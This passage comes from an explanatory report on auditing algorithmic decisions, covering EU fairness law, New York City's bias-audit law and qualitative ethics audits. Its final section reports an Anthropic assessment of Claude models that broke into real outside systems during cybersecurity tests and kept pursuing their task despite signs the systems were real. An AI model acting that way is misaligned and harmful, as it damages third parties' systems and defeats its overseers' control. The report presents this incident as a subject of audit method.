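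Weerts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A developer who asks what value of a fairness metric makes a system lawful will usually be told that it depends. Their subtitle, "Why the Law is not a Decision Tree", refers to a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. EU law does have a sequence of questions, from the protected characteristic to the justification, but each one takes interpretation to answer, and the Court can change them.

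In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the European Court of Justice considered a company that offered its pension scheme only to full-time workers. The EEC Treaty guaranteed equal pay for women and men, and the scheme did not mention sex. The Court held that the scheme could still discriminate if far more women than men worked part-time, which introduced the idea of indirect discrimination into EU law. A compliance checker programmed with the earlier law would have passed the scheme.

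A fairness metric can also flag differences that the law does not forbid. The EU directives prohibit discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, but not discrimination by age or income. Member states may go further. A wide gap in loan approvals between people in their twenties and people in their fifties might matter ethically without breaching the directives.

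### The same figures, lawful and unlawful

Legal compliance can depend heavily on justification, as an invented example shows. A bank in the EU offers car loans only to people who work full-time. One thousand men and one thousand women apply, and the bank's model approves 80 per cent of the full-time workers of each sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Full-time workers | 900 | 600 |
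| Approved | 720 | 480 |
| Approval rate among full-time workers | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 72% | 48% |

The Court of Justice has tied the comparison to the people whom the contested rule can affect. Here the rule affects all applicants, so a court would probably look at the gap of 24 percentage points and ask the bank to justify it. The bank might call its system fair because the two rates are equal among full-time workers, but that comparison is valid only if the bank was entitled to exclude everyone else, which a part-time worker would dispute.

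To do that, the bank has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Suppose its aim is to avoid lending to people who cannot repay. In its records, part-time workers default three times as often as full-time workers with the same income and debts. The bank has also tried assessing applicants by income and repayment history, but this failed to identify the risky loans. A court could accept that the bank did not have a less harmful way to protect itself and its customers, in which case the rates of 72 and 48 per cent would be lawful.

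Suppose instead that part-time workers repay as reliably as full-time workers with the same income and debts. The bank excluded them because a manager assumed they were less committed. An income check would have protected the bank equally well. The approval rates are still 72 and 48 per cent, but the rule is unnecessary and the bank has discriminated unlawfully. An evaluator who saw only the approval rates could not tell the two banks apart.

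Wachter and colleagues still want courts and companies to use a common statistical baseline, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals among people who are alike in relevant ways. Among all applicants to this bank, women make up 65 per cent of the refusals (520 of 800) and 40 per cent of the approvals (480 of 1,200). Among full-time workers, they make up 40 per cent of both, so the measure shows no disparity. Somebody therefore has to decide which similarities are relevant. Comparing people with similar incomes might be reasonable, but comparing only people with full-time jobs would hide the effect of the rule. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit and offer the measure as a consistent way to gather evidence, not as a way to reach a verdict.

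### Should legislators fix a threshold?

Current law sets no threshold, but legislators could enact one. Wachter and colleagues themselves describe three problems that support doing so. National courts have used contradictory statistical tests, so protection varies across Europe. A company that wants to discriminate can choose the fairness metric that makes it look best. People whom an algorithm disadvantages may never find out, because they do not see how it treats others. A regulator with a fixed threshold could check every large lender without waiting for a complaint.

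Kaplow's work on rules and standards also gives an economic reason. A rule costs more to write than a standard, because legislators must decide its content in advance, but it costs less to follow and enforce. Rules are therefore most worthwhile for conduct that occurs often and in similar forms. Algorithmic lending fits that description better than most conduct that courts judge.

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) also call for "clear guidelines" in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, but do not give a number. They trained models on three datasets while pushing them towards equal selection rates for different groups, and the results varied by dataset. All three datasets were American and none was about lending, so the experiment provides little evidence about EU credit. The authors nevertheless favour the contextual approach, concluding that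 whether a decision is legally fair depends on the case and its justification.

If the EU made it unlawful for women's approval rate to fall below 80 per cent of men's, both versions of the bank in the car-loan example would fail, even though one has a sound reason for the gap and the other has none. Both approve 48 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men, and 48 is only 67 per cent of 72. Either bank could comply by cutting men's approval rate to 60 per cent, since 48 is 80 per cent of 60. It would then turn away 120 men whom it now approves, without approving any more women. A lender that approved 72 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women would pass even if the gap came from a pointless rule.

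Wachter and colleagues fear that fairness thresholds "frozen" in code would shift power from judges to developers. This objection is weaker if a parliament sets the threshold by statute, because voters can at least remove legislators. Their point about context still holds, because a parliament cannot know in advance why each lender's figures differ.

A statutory threshold would be better used to trigger a duty to justify. If the ratio fell below 80 per cent, the bank would have to justify its rule, as it must now once a claimant has made a sufficient case. Of the two banks, only the one with good records could do so. A ratio above 80 per cent should not protect a bank from other evidence, or lenders would have good reason to aim just above the threshold. The law would also have to specify who counts as an applicant and how many applications the calculation needs, since in a branch with ten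 applicants of each sex, one decision moves a group's approval rate by ten percentage points.

Such a trigger would be harder to apply to ethnicity than to sex, since a bank cannot calculate approval rates for groups it has not recorded. EU data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus lets both providers of high-risk systems and the companies that deploy them use this data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require companies that deploy the systems to look for bias in this way, so legislators who wanted a threshold for ethnicity would also need to decide whether to require the data.

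### What a number can settle

A measurement can settle a legal question when the law specifies what to measure, how to measure it and which value matters. For example, it can show whether a bank answered within 30 days, unless there is a dispute over when the application was complete. It can show whether a developer passed 10²⁵ operations, but this determines only whether the presumption applies. A test result can also show whether a provider met the threshold it set for itself under Article 9.

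Numbers can inform, and even change, a decision about whether that threshold was appropriate, whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether a disparity is justified, but they can't settle it. Suppose the bank could replace its full-time rule with an income check, which would let it approve 150 more women but raise its loan losses from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent of the money it lends. A judge could hardly decide the case sensibly without those estimates, and if losses rose to 6 per cent, the bank would have a much stronger defence. But even if both sides accept the figures, the judge still has to decide whether avoiding the extra 0.2 per cent makes the rule necessary.

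## New York City's numeric audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the figures. Companies must calculate their disparities, but the law does not outlaw any of them. It can cover the software a bank uses to sort job applications, but not the bank's credit model. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, and several teams have since examined the results.

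### What the law requires

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) added rules on "automated employment decision tools" to the city's administrative code. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that employers may use such a tool only if they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of it on its website. The department can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

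The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. Suppose two banks buy the same program for ranking applicants. One gives the ranking 60 per cent of the weight and the interview 40, and the other does the reverse. The first bank needs an audit, but the second does not unless it lets the ranking overrule its interviewers.

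DLA Piper also describes a right for candidates to "opt out" of the tool. Wright and colleagues read the law more narrowly, saying that candidates can ask for a different assessment but the employer has to provide one only where another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

The audit consists of simple arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Auditors must calculate the ratio for both sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

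Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. Most readers compare the figures with the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that flags a ratio below 0.8. The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, has treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice has an adverse impact on a group.

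### What the impact ratio measures

The ratio shows how large a disparity is, but not whether chance could have produced it. Two invented employers illustrate the difference.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50 of 100 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Women selected | 38 of 100 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | about 1.7 | about 2.2 |
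| Significant at 5 per cent? | No | Yes |

The value z is the gap between the two selection rates divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. The small employer selected 88 of 200 applicants, or 44 per cent, so the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.070. Dividing the gap of 0.12 by this gives a z of about 1.7. By convention, statisticians call a difference significant at 5 per cent if z exceeds 1.96. If the small employer's tool favoured neither sex, a gap at least this wide would occur about 9 times in 100. For the large employer, the figure is between 2 and 3 times in 100.

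The four-fifths rule therefore flags the small employer, whose disparity might be due to chance, and passes the large one, whose disparity probably isn't. Publishing a confidence interval, a range of ratios compatible with the data, would make this visible. At the usual 95 per cent level, the small employer's interval runs from 0.55 to 1.04, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The large employer's runs from 0.82 to 0.99, so its tool very likely selects women less often, though by a margin the rule tolerates.

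The ratio also exaggerates small gaps when an employer selects a small share of applicants. If a tool advances 10 of 1,000 men and 7 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.70, although three more women would close the gap. If it advances 900 of the men and 730 of the women, the ratio is 0.81 and the employer passes, although 170 fewer women than men advance. Neither ratio measures whether the tool picks good workers. An employer in a discrimination case could defend a disparity by showing that its test relates to the job, but a Local Law 144 audit doesn't cover that.

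### Scores without a cut-off

Many hiring tools score each applicant, say from 0 to 100, and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. They then divide each group's share by the highest share of any group, as they do with selection rates.

Counting scores above the median works well only for an employer that advances about half its applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a bank's hiring test, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00. But if the bank interviews only the top 20 scorers, 17 men and 3 women, the ratio at its actual cut-off is 3/17, or 0.18. The women's scores cluster in the middle while the men's are more spread out, and a count at the median does not show that difference. The audit can also overstate a disparity.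 If 60 men and 40 women score above the median, it reports 0.67, even if the bank screens out only the 20 lowest scorers, 10 of each sex, and so advances men and women at the same rate.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the published audits, calls the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. It recommends that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores. It also cites Filippi and colleagues, who criticised the metric in 2023, before the law took effect, and proposed alternatives that take better account of cut-offs. The city could adopt such a measure without changing anything else in the law.

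### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year because the city keeps no public register. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They extracted the figures into one dataset.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio fell below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. *Null Compliance* counted individual ratios rather than audits, and found that 96 per cent exceeded 0.8. The two results can be consistent because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, then 56 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

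Some of the published numbers do not meet the law's definition of an impact ratio. Dividing by the highest group's selection rate can never give more than 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors mostly disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison. The law lets them omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in practice often removes Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans from the results. If a tool selects 60 per cent of a very small group (12 of 20 applicants), 50 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, the Black applicants' ratio is 0.90 when measured against white applicants but 0.75 when measured against the small group.

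Missing data are a bigger problem than any of these. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could affect the results. If s of a group's n known applicants advance, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). The lower figure is the rate if every unknown applicant belonged to the group and none advanced, and the higher figure is the rate if they all belonged to it and advanced.

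Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, and another 40 applicants don't state their sex. The reported ratio is 0.90. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/140, or 32 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.21. Across the audits that disclosed enough information, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28 per cent. Even so, a reader often can't tell from a published ratio of 0.9 whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the law doesn't require this.

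About 75 per cent of the reports used records of real applicants, but some of those applicants may have applied to other employers, because the law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a bank's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. The auditor adds records from other employers, where the same tool selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50 and 48 per cent, and the bank posts a ratio of 0.96 on its website. JetBlue, Pfizer and others separately posted audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue, and these had so many identical figures that Gerchick and colleagues think they probably report the same analyses. Outsiders often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included.

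Auditors may use "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports were based on it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores tend to be equal across groups regardless of how the tool treats real people, so the resulting ratio provides no evidence about the tool.

Employers and vendors nevertheless drew firm conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". An auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

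### Which employers publish

All of these audits come from employers and vendors that chose to post them online or decided they had to. Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. Eighteen employers (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit, and 13 (about 3 per cent) had posted a notice.

An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law or is exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Some of the 95 per cent of employers for which no audit was found may not use hiring software. Others may use it but give it too little weight to fall under the law, and only they know how much weight they give it. An employer may also send its notices by email, which the law permits. Researchers therefore can't calculate a rate of non-compliance, although they can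 count the employers that comply.

The published figures probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, because employers with bad results have more reason to keep them private. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a discrimination case can cost an employer much more, and a published audit could help the claimants. No federal agency has promised to protect employers from such claims if they publish. A cautious lawyer might advise a bank with a ratio of 0.6 to reduce the software's weight in hiring decisions until the law no longer applies, or not to publish the audit.

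Suppose 100 employers use comparable tools, and 50 of them have a ratio below 0.8 for some group. If only 5 of those 50 publish their audits, while 20 of the other 50 do, then 80 per cent of the published audits will show no ratio below 0.8, although this is true of only 50 per cent of the employers. If only 2 of the employers with low ratios publish the next year, the published results will seem to improve even though no employer has changed its tool. Researchers therefore cannot use the audits to find out whether the law has reduced discrimination.

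We don't know how strong this effect is. Employers do sometimes publish unflattering results, since half of the audits include low ratios. A high ratio can also have an innocent explanation, because vendors that know about the four-fifths rule may have adjusted their tools to meet it before any audit.

Interviews with auditors suggest that selection also takes place within the audits. Groves and colleagues, as summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, heard from audit providers who struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers lease their tools, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's systems. The providers also worried that the law leaves enough room for interpretation that a dishonest company could cherry-pick, for instance by comparing several time periods or pools of employers and publishing the best ratio. The same study analysed public comments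 on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out characteristics such as age and disability.

### One problem or seventeen

The city might have corrected some of this by checking, but the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17.

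None of these potential violations has been proved, and one company may account for several. But the gap is too large for this to explain, and some omissions are easy to see. In 86 per cent of the audits they analysed, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. According to the Comptroller, the department made these decisions without using its own enforcement workbook or the technical help it had arranged to get from another city office.

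The small number of complaints also proved little. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75 per cent never reached the department. Applicants who don't know that a program rejected them are also unlikely to call. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) therefore warns employers not to mistake little enforcement for low risk. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

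Stricter enforcement would put more audits online and fill in missing dates, but it would not change the median test or stop employers from relying on pooled data, because the law allows both. A better metric would not stop a bank from deciding that its software is out of scope. Preventing that would take a broader definition, such as one that covers every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. This would make bad results harder to hide, but only for employers the definition covers.

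### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" modeled on financial auditing. The auditor calculates the same impact ratios but also uses written criteria to check how the company governs the tool and whether it has assessed the risks.

If two banks' hiring tools both have a ratio of 0.76 for women, the banks publish the same number under Local Law 144 and have met their duty. A criterion auditor would ask who received the figure and whether that person had the authority to act on it. At the first bank, the head of recruitment might have investigated, found that the tool penalised gaps in employment, and told the vendor to remove that factor. The second bank might have sent the report straight to its web team to publish. The auditor could also ask whether either bank had considered applicants with disabilities,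 for whom the law requires no ratio.

An applicant or a regulator would learn much more from this than from the figure of 0.76, and the auditor would have a basis for a conclusion. Gerchick and colleagues note that auditors who want to announce a "pass" currently have to invent their own standard. But a bank with a diligent governance committee can still have a biased tool, and if half its applicants' data are missing, the committee is working from the same poor ratio as everyone else. A more thorough audit also gives employers a stronger motive to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Adding governance and risk to the audit would therefore remedy the metric's narrowness, but it would work best alongside a wider definition and a public register.

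### Disparate impact after June 2026

Because Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, a low ratio has legal consequences only under other laws. The main federal one is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its disparate impact test is much like the one the CFPB removed from Regulation B, but it also requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases in employment, as it has in credit. Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* notes that workers can still sue, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC also removed a May 2023 document that had encouraged employers to test AI tools for adverse impact.

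On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and challenged the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to a summary by OPM, the federal personnel office, the opinion concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage "race-conscious decision-making". *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office would limit liability to practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office would also presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. On that view, a ratio of 0.76 would not on its own require an employer to justify its hiring tool.

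Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind the courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes a detailed rebuttal of this one by former EEOC chairs, general counsel and other practitioners, who consider the opinion legally flawed and likely to mislead employers.

The guidelines seem to remain in effect for now. The EEOC has put rescinding them on its regulatory agenda, which National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes as a statement of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The obligation to keep records continues. On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, a White House office approved the collection of information under the guidelines until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

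Another federal change could directly affect New York's audits, because Local Law 144 takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1 report, in which large companies tell the EEOC each year how many workers they employ from each group. The EEOC proposed abolishing the report in July 2026, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 on 8 December to do so. The city's rules refer to the categories that employers are "required" to report, so once that requirement ends, the city may need to write its own list to avoid disputes over which groups an audit must cover.

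Some states have taken the opposite approach from New York City. Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, regardless of intent. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for such groups. Washington Legal Foundation reports that the state has postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees. Illinois requires no audit and specifies no ratio, so employers must decide for themselves what to measure to find out whether their tools are lawful.

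Connecticut considered New York's model but dropped the audit requirement. Its law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants and employees about automated tools and bars employers from using the tools as a defense against discrimination claims. Courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Employers therefore have a reason to measure disparities and keep the results, but they don't have to show them to anyone until a dispute arises.

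## How a qualitative audit reaches its findings

An auditor can complete the audit required by New York's law with a table of applicants and a calculator, but checking whether a bank gives rejected applicants the true reasons takes more investigation. The auditor usually follows the same order as in a financial audit, planning first, then gathering and testing the evidence, then reporting. A hypothetical audit of a bank's refusal letters shows which decisions during this work affect the result.

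### An audit of refusal letters

The auditor and the bank first agree on the scope, which here is every car loan the bank refused between January and June, along with the letters, the model and any staff decisions to overrule the model. If the scope covered only the model, the auditor could report that the model works as designed without reading the letters.

The auditor then sets the criteria. Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, so the auditor asks whether the factor in the letter played a part in the decision, and whether it was among the factors that lowered the applicant's score most. The auditor should settle these questions before seeing the files, because afterwards they may be tempted to define "principal" in a way that makes the letters pass or fail. An ethical pledge, such as a promise to "treat customers with respect", would need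 more interpretation than this rule.

According to the bank's written policy, the reasons in its refusal letters come from the model. In an interview, the employee who maintains the letter program explains that the bank replaced the model in April but never updated the program, which still picks from the old model's list of reasons. The new model counts recent overdrafts, which are not on that list. The auditor then watches staff send the letters without checking them, and reads transcripts of the chats in which some applicants asked the bank's chatbot about their refusal. Finally, the auditor draws 40 refusals at random and compares each letter with the model's record.

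Nine of the 40 letters, all dated after the change in April, give a reason that played no part in the decision. In most of the nine, the model had marked the applicant down for overdrafts, but the letter cited insufficient income. The auditor can now conclude that the bank has sent some applicants false reasons since April, contrary to Regulation B, because it changed the model without changing the letter program. The bank can dispute the facts, the reading of the regulation or the explanation.

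The bank responds that it sent corrected letters to two of the nine applicants within days. The auditor checks the dates and lowers the count to seven. The bank also wants the report to call the problem a "technical delay". The auditor refuses because this would change a judgement, not correct a fact. Three months later, the auditor reads a new sample of letters. A revised policy would not show that the problem was fixed, since the old policy was also correct on paper.

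The program used the outdated list for every letter after April, so the fault extends to refusals that nobody sampled, including those where the letter was right only because an old reason happened to fit. This finding does not depend on the percentage of wrong letters, which a sample of 40 estimates poorly. With seven wrong letters in the sample, the true rate among all the refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 32 per cent. Even if the auditor had found none, a rate of 7 per cent would have been possible. Checking a thousand letters would give a much better estimate of the rate, but it would not by itself reveal the cause.

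### Ethics-based auditing and capAI

When the criteria are ethical principles, researchers call the process ethics-based auditing. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) gives three reasons to expect it to help: regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance, attention to ethics during design can prevent harm, and an auditor independent of the company is more likely to be objective. Mökander also warns that, without established practices, an audit may do more harm than good by giving a false sense of security.

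*capAI*, a procedure published in March 2022, puts the idea into practice. It is mainly for companies that assess their own high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, as the provider of a credit model will. The company works through 40 items covering the system's life: 9 on design, 11 on development, 11 on evaluation, 7 on operation and 2 on retirement. Each item specifies who should answer it and what evidence to supply. For example, a data scientist has to describe how the model performs on "protected attributes", such as sex, and the product owner has to describe how users can complain. The company can then publish a scorecard that outlines the system's purpose, values, data and governance. *capAI* suggests adding a numeric risk score to the scorecard.

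A company can complete most of the items by showing that it has done or documented something. A bank could truthfully complete the item on protected attributes by recording that its model misjudges women far more often than men. Another item requires the model to meet performance criteria, but the bank chooses those criteria. The procedure is therefore more useful as a list of evidence to collect than as proof that a credit model is fair. It is also based on the draft of the AI Act, so completing it may not satisfy the law as passed.

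### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe a real audit of this kind. They followed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit, sitting in on meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. An unnamed outside firm carried out the audit in late 2021. The firm examined how the company governed AI overall and then looked more closely at selected projects, but did not run technical tests on any AI models. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee.

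AstraZeneca had prepared the criteria before the audit began. According to Mökander and Floridi, the company had written its own compliance document that turned the principle "Fair" into statements to check, though Wu credits the auditor with this step.

The scope was harder to settle. One manager objected that the team was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. AstraZeneca avoided arguing about the definition of AI by listing examples of what was in and out of scope. A statistical test that a researcher ran while analysing data was out, but an automated test that sorted patients into the groups of a clinical trial was in. Because these examples were not an inventory of projects, the auditors depended on the business to identify projects to examine. A bank that chose which of its lending systems to show an auditor could likewise leave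 out the worst one, deliberately or by accident.

Other problems came from the size of the company, which employed more than 76,000 people. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, such as privacy breaches, while sales staff thought of financial and contractual risks. At the time of the audit, staff in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document. The auditors also asked how project teams had collected and cleaned their data. One employee had tried and failed to get access to the data for a system that involved an outside partner, and so could not answer.

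Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties were those of governing any large organisation. Their examples support this. The auditors had trouble finding out which projects existed and getting a partner to share its data, and a better fairness metric would not have solved either problem. A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor would have the same trouble getting the vendor's data.

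Some employees doubted that the audit was about AI at all, because it covered only assumptions and documentation. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach, arguing that it requires less access to confidential code and data and can improve systems that the company has yet to build. But they accept that an audit without technical tests cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. Such an audit can also miss a fault that already exists. At the invented bank, an auditor who read only the policy would have approved the letters, and one who also held interviews would have found the fault only if the right employee mentioned the outdated list.

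The AstraZeneca auditors learned more from conversation than they would have from a yes-or-no checklist. They asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, and one auditor said the richest information came from listening to the answers and following them up. Managers also discussed the principles with their teams because an audit was coming, though several interviewees worried that preparing for it was taking up too much attention.

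The study covers one company, AstraZeneca, which also funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship. The study is good evidence of what makes such an audit difficult. It can't show whether the audit made the company's AI more ethical, because Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved.

### What auditors say about their work

Auditors elsewhere describe similar difficulties. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 AI ethics auditors at 23 organisations in seven countries in 2022. The auditors broadly followed the stages of a financial audit but concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, partly because regulators did. Many clients lacked basic records of which data their models used, so the auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to start keeping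 them.

The auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers, risk staff and executives, and seldom to the public or to vulnerable groups. At a bank, such an audit might never hear from rejected applicants, who might be the first to notice a false reason in a rejection letter. Almost every audit produced a technical report, which nearly always went only to the client. Many auditors had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some were surprised to be asked about one. One internal auditor had planned to define and measure fairness and then separate fair systems from unfair ones, but abandoned the idea after reading more about the subject.

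Auditing also overlapped with consulting. Several auditors built models to improve a client's accuracy or reduce its bias, and outside auditors hoped the client would hire them again. An auditor who has helped build a credit model is poorly placed to judge it a year later. Many interviewees doubted that they were doing "true" auditing.

These interviews predate the final AI Act and come almost entirely from private companies. Schiff and colleagues invited 100 people, but only 34 took part. Practice may have improved since, but the study gives little reason to assume that something called an "AI ethics audit" was independent or that outsiders could read the result.

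### Making a judgement checkable

A qualitative audit depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, and another auditor might have asked different questions at the bank or believed different people. Researchers can measure how often auditors disagree, but even a single auditor can work in a way that makes a mistaken judgement likely to be discovered.

One safeguard is to base a finding on several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If the head of lending says the letters are accurate and has written the same in a policy, the auditor has only one source. The model's records are a second source, because the model produced them while making the decisions and nobody wrote them to defend the letters.

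Auditors can also keep a record that lets someone else trace the conclusion back to the individual letters. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. METR published its original review and an updated version, with an appendix that describes the review process and the differences between the two. Readers can see how the review changed, but they cannot inspect all the evidence.

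The auditor should also look for cases that would contradict the finding. Once the auditor suspects the outdated list, the most useful files are the letters from before April. If several of those also contain false reasons, the list cannot be the whole explanation.

Finally, the people under assessment should be able to correct factual errors, as the bank did with two of its letters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI, recommends giving those companies structured opportunities to do this without letting them unduly influence the conclusions.

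These safeguards cannot settle a disagreement about the standard itself, such as whether a blunt but accurate letter to a customer is respectful.

### Reading the record of a model's misconduct

The same safeguards apply when the evidence is a transcript of what an AI model did. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected.

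Anthropic had already described three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September, after examining the three incidents with four kinds of evidence, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said it believed.

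| Evidence | What the investigators did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Read the model's explanations alongside its actions | A model does not always write down everything that affects its actions |
| Follow-up questions | Paused the transcript partway and asked the model about its situation | The wording of the question affects the answer |
| Edited replays | Changed the transcript, for example by adding signs that a system was real, and ran the model again from that point | A replay cannot fully reproduce the original conditions |
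| Internal activity | Used tools that describe the model's internal activity in words | The tools can produce false descriptions |

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When the investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 per cent of its actions. In replays, stronger signs that a system was real made the model mention the possibility more often but did not significantly change what it did. It consistently dropped its original plan only when the transcript stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and that its interpretation of the evidence was biased towards continuing its task.

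The investigators also simulated the incident and calculated failure rates. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates suggest that the newer models are safer, but they do not show why a model fails.

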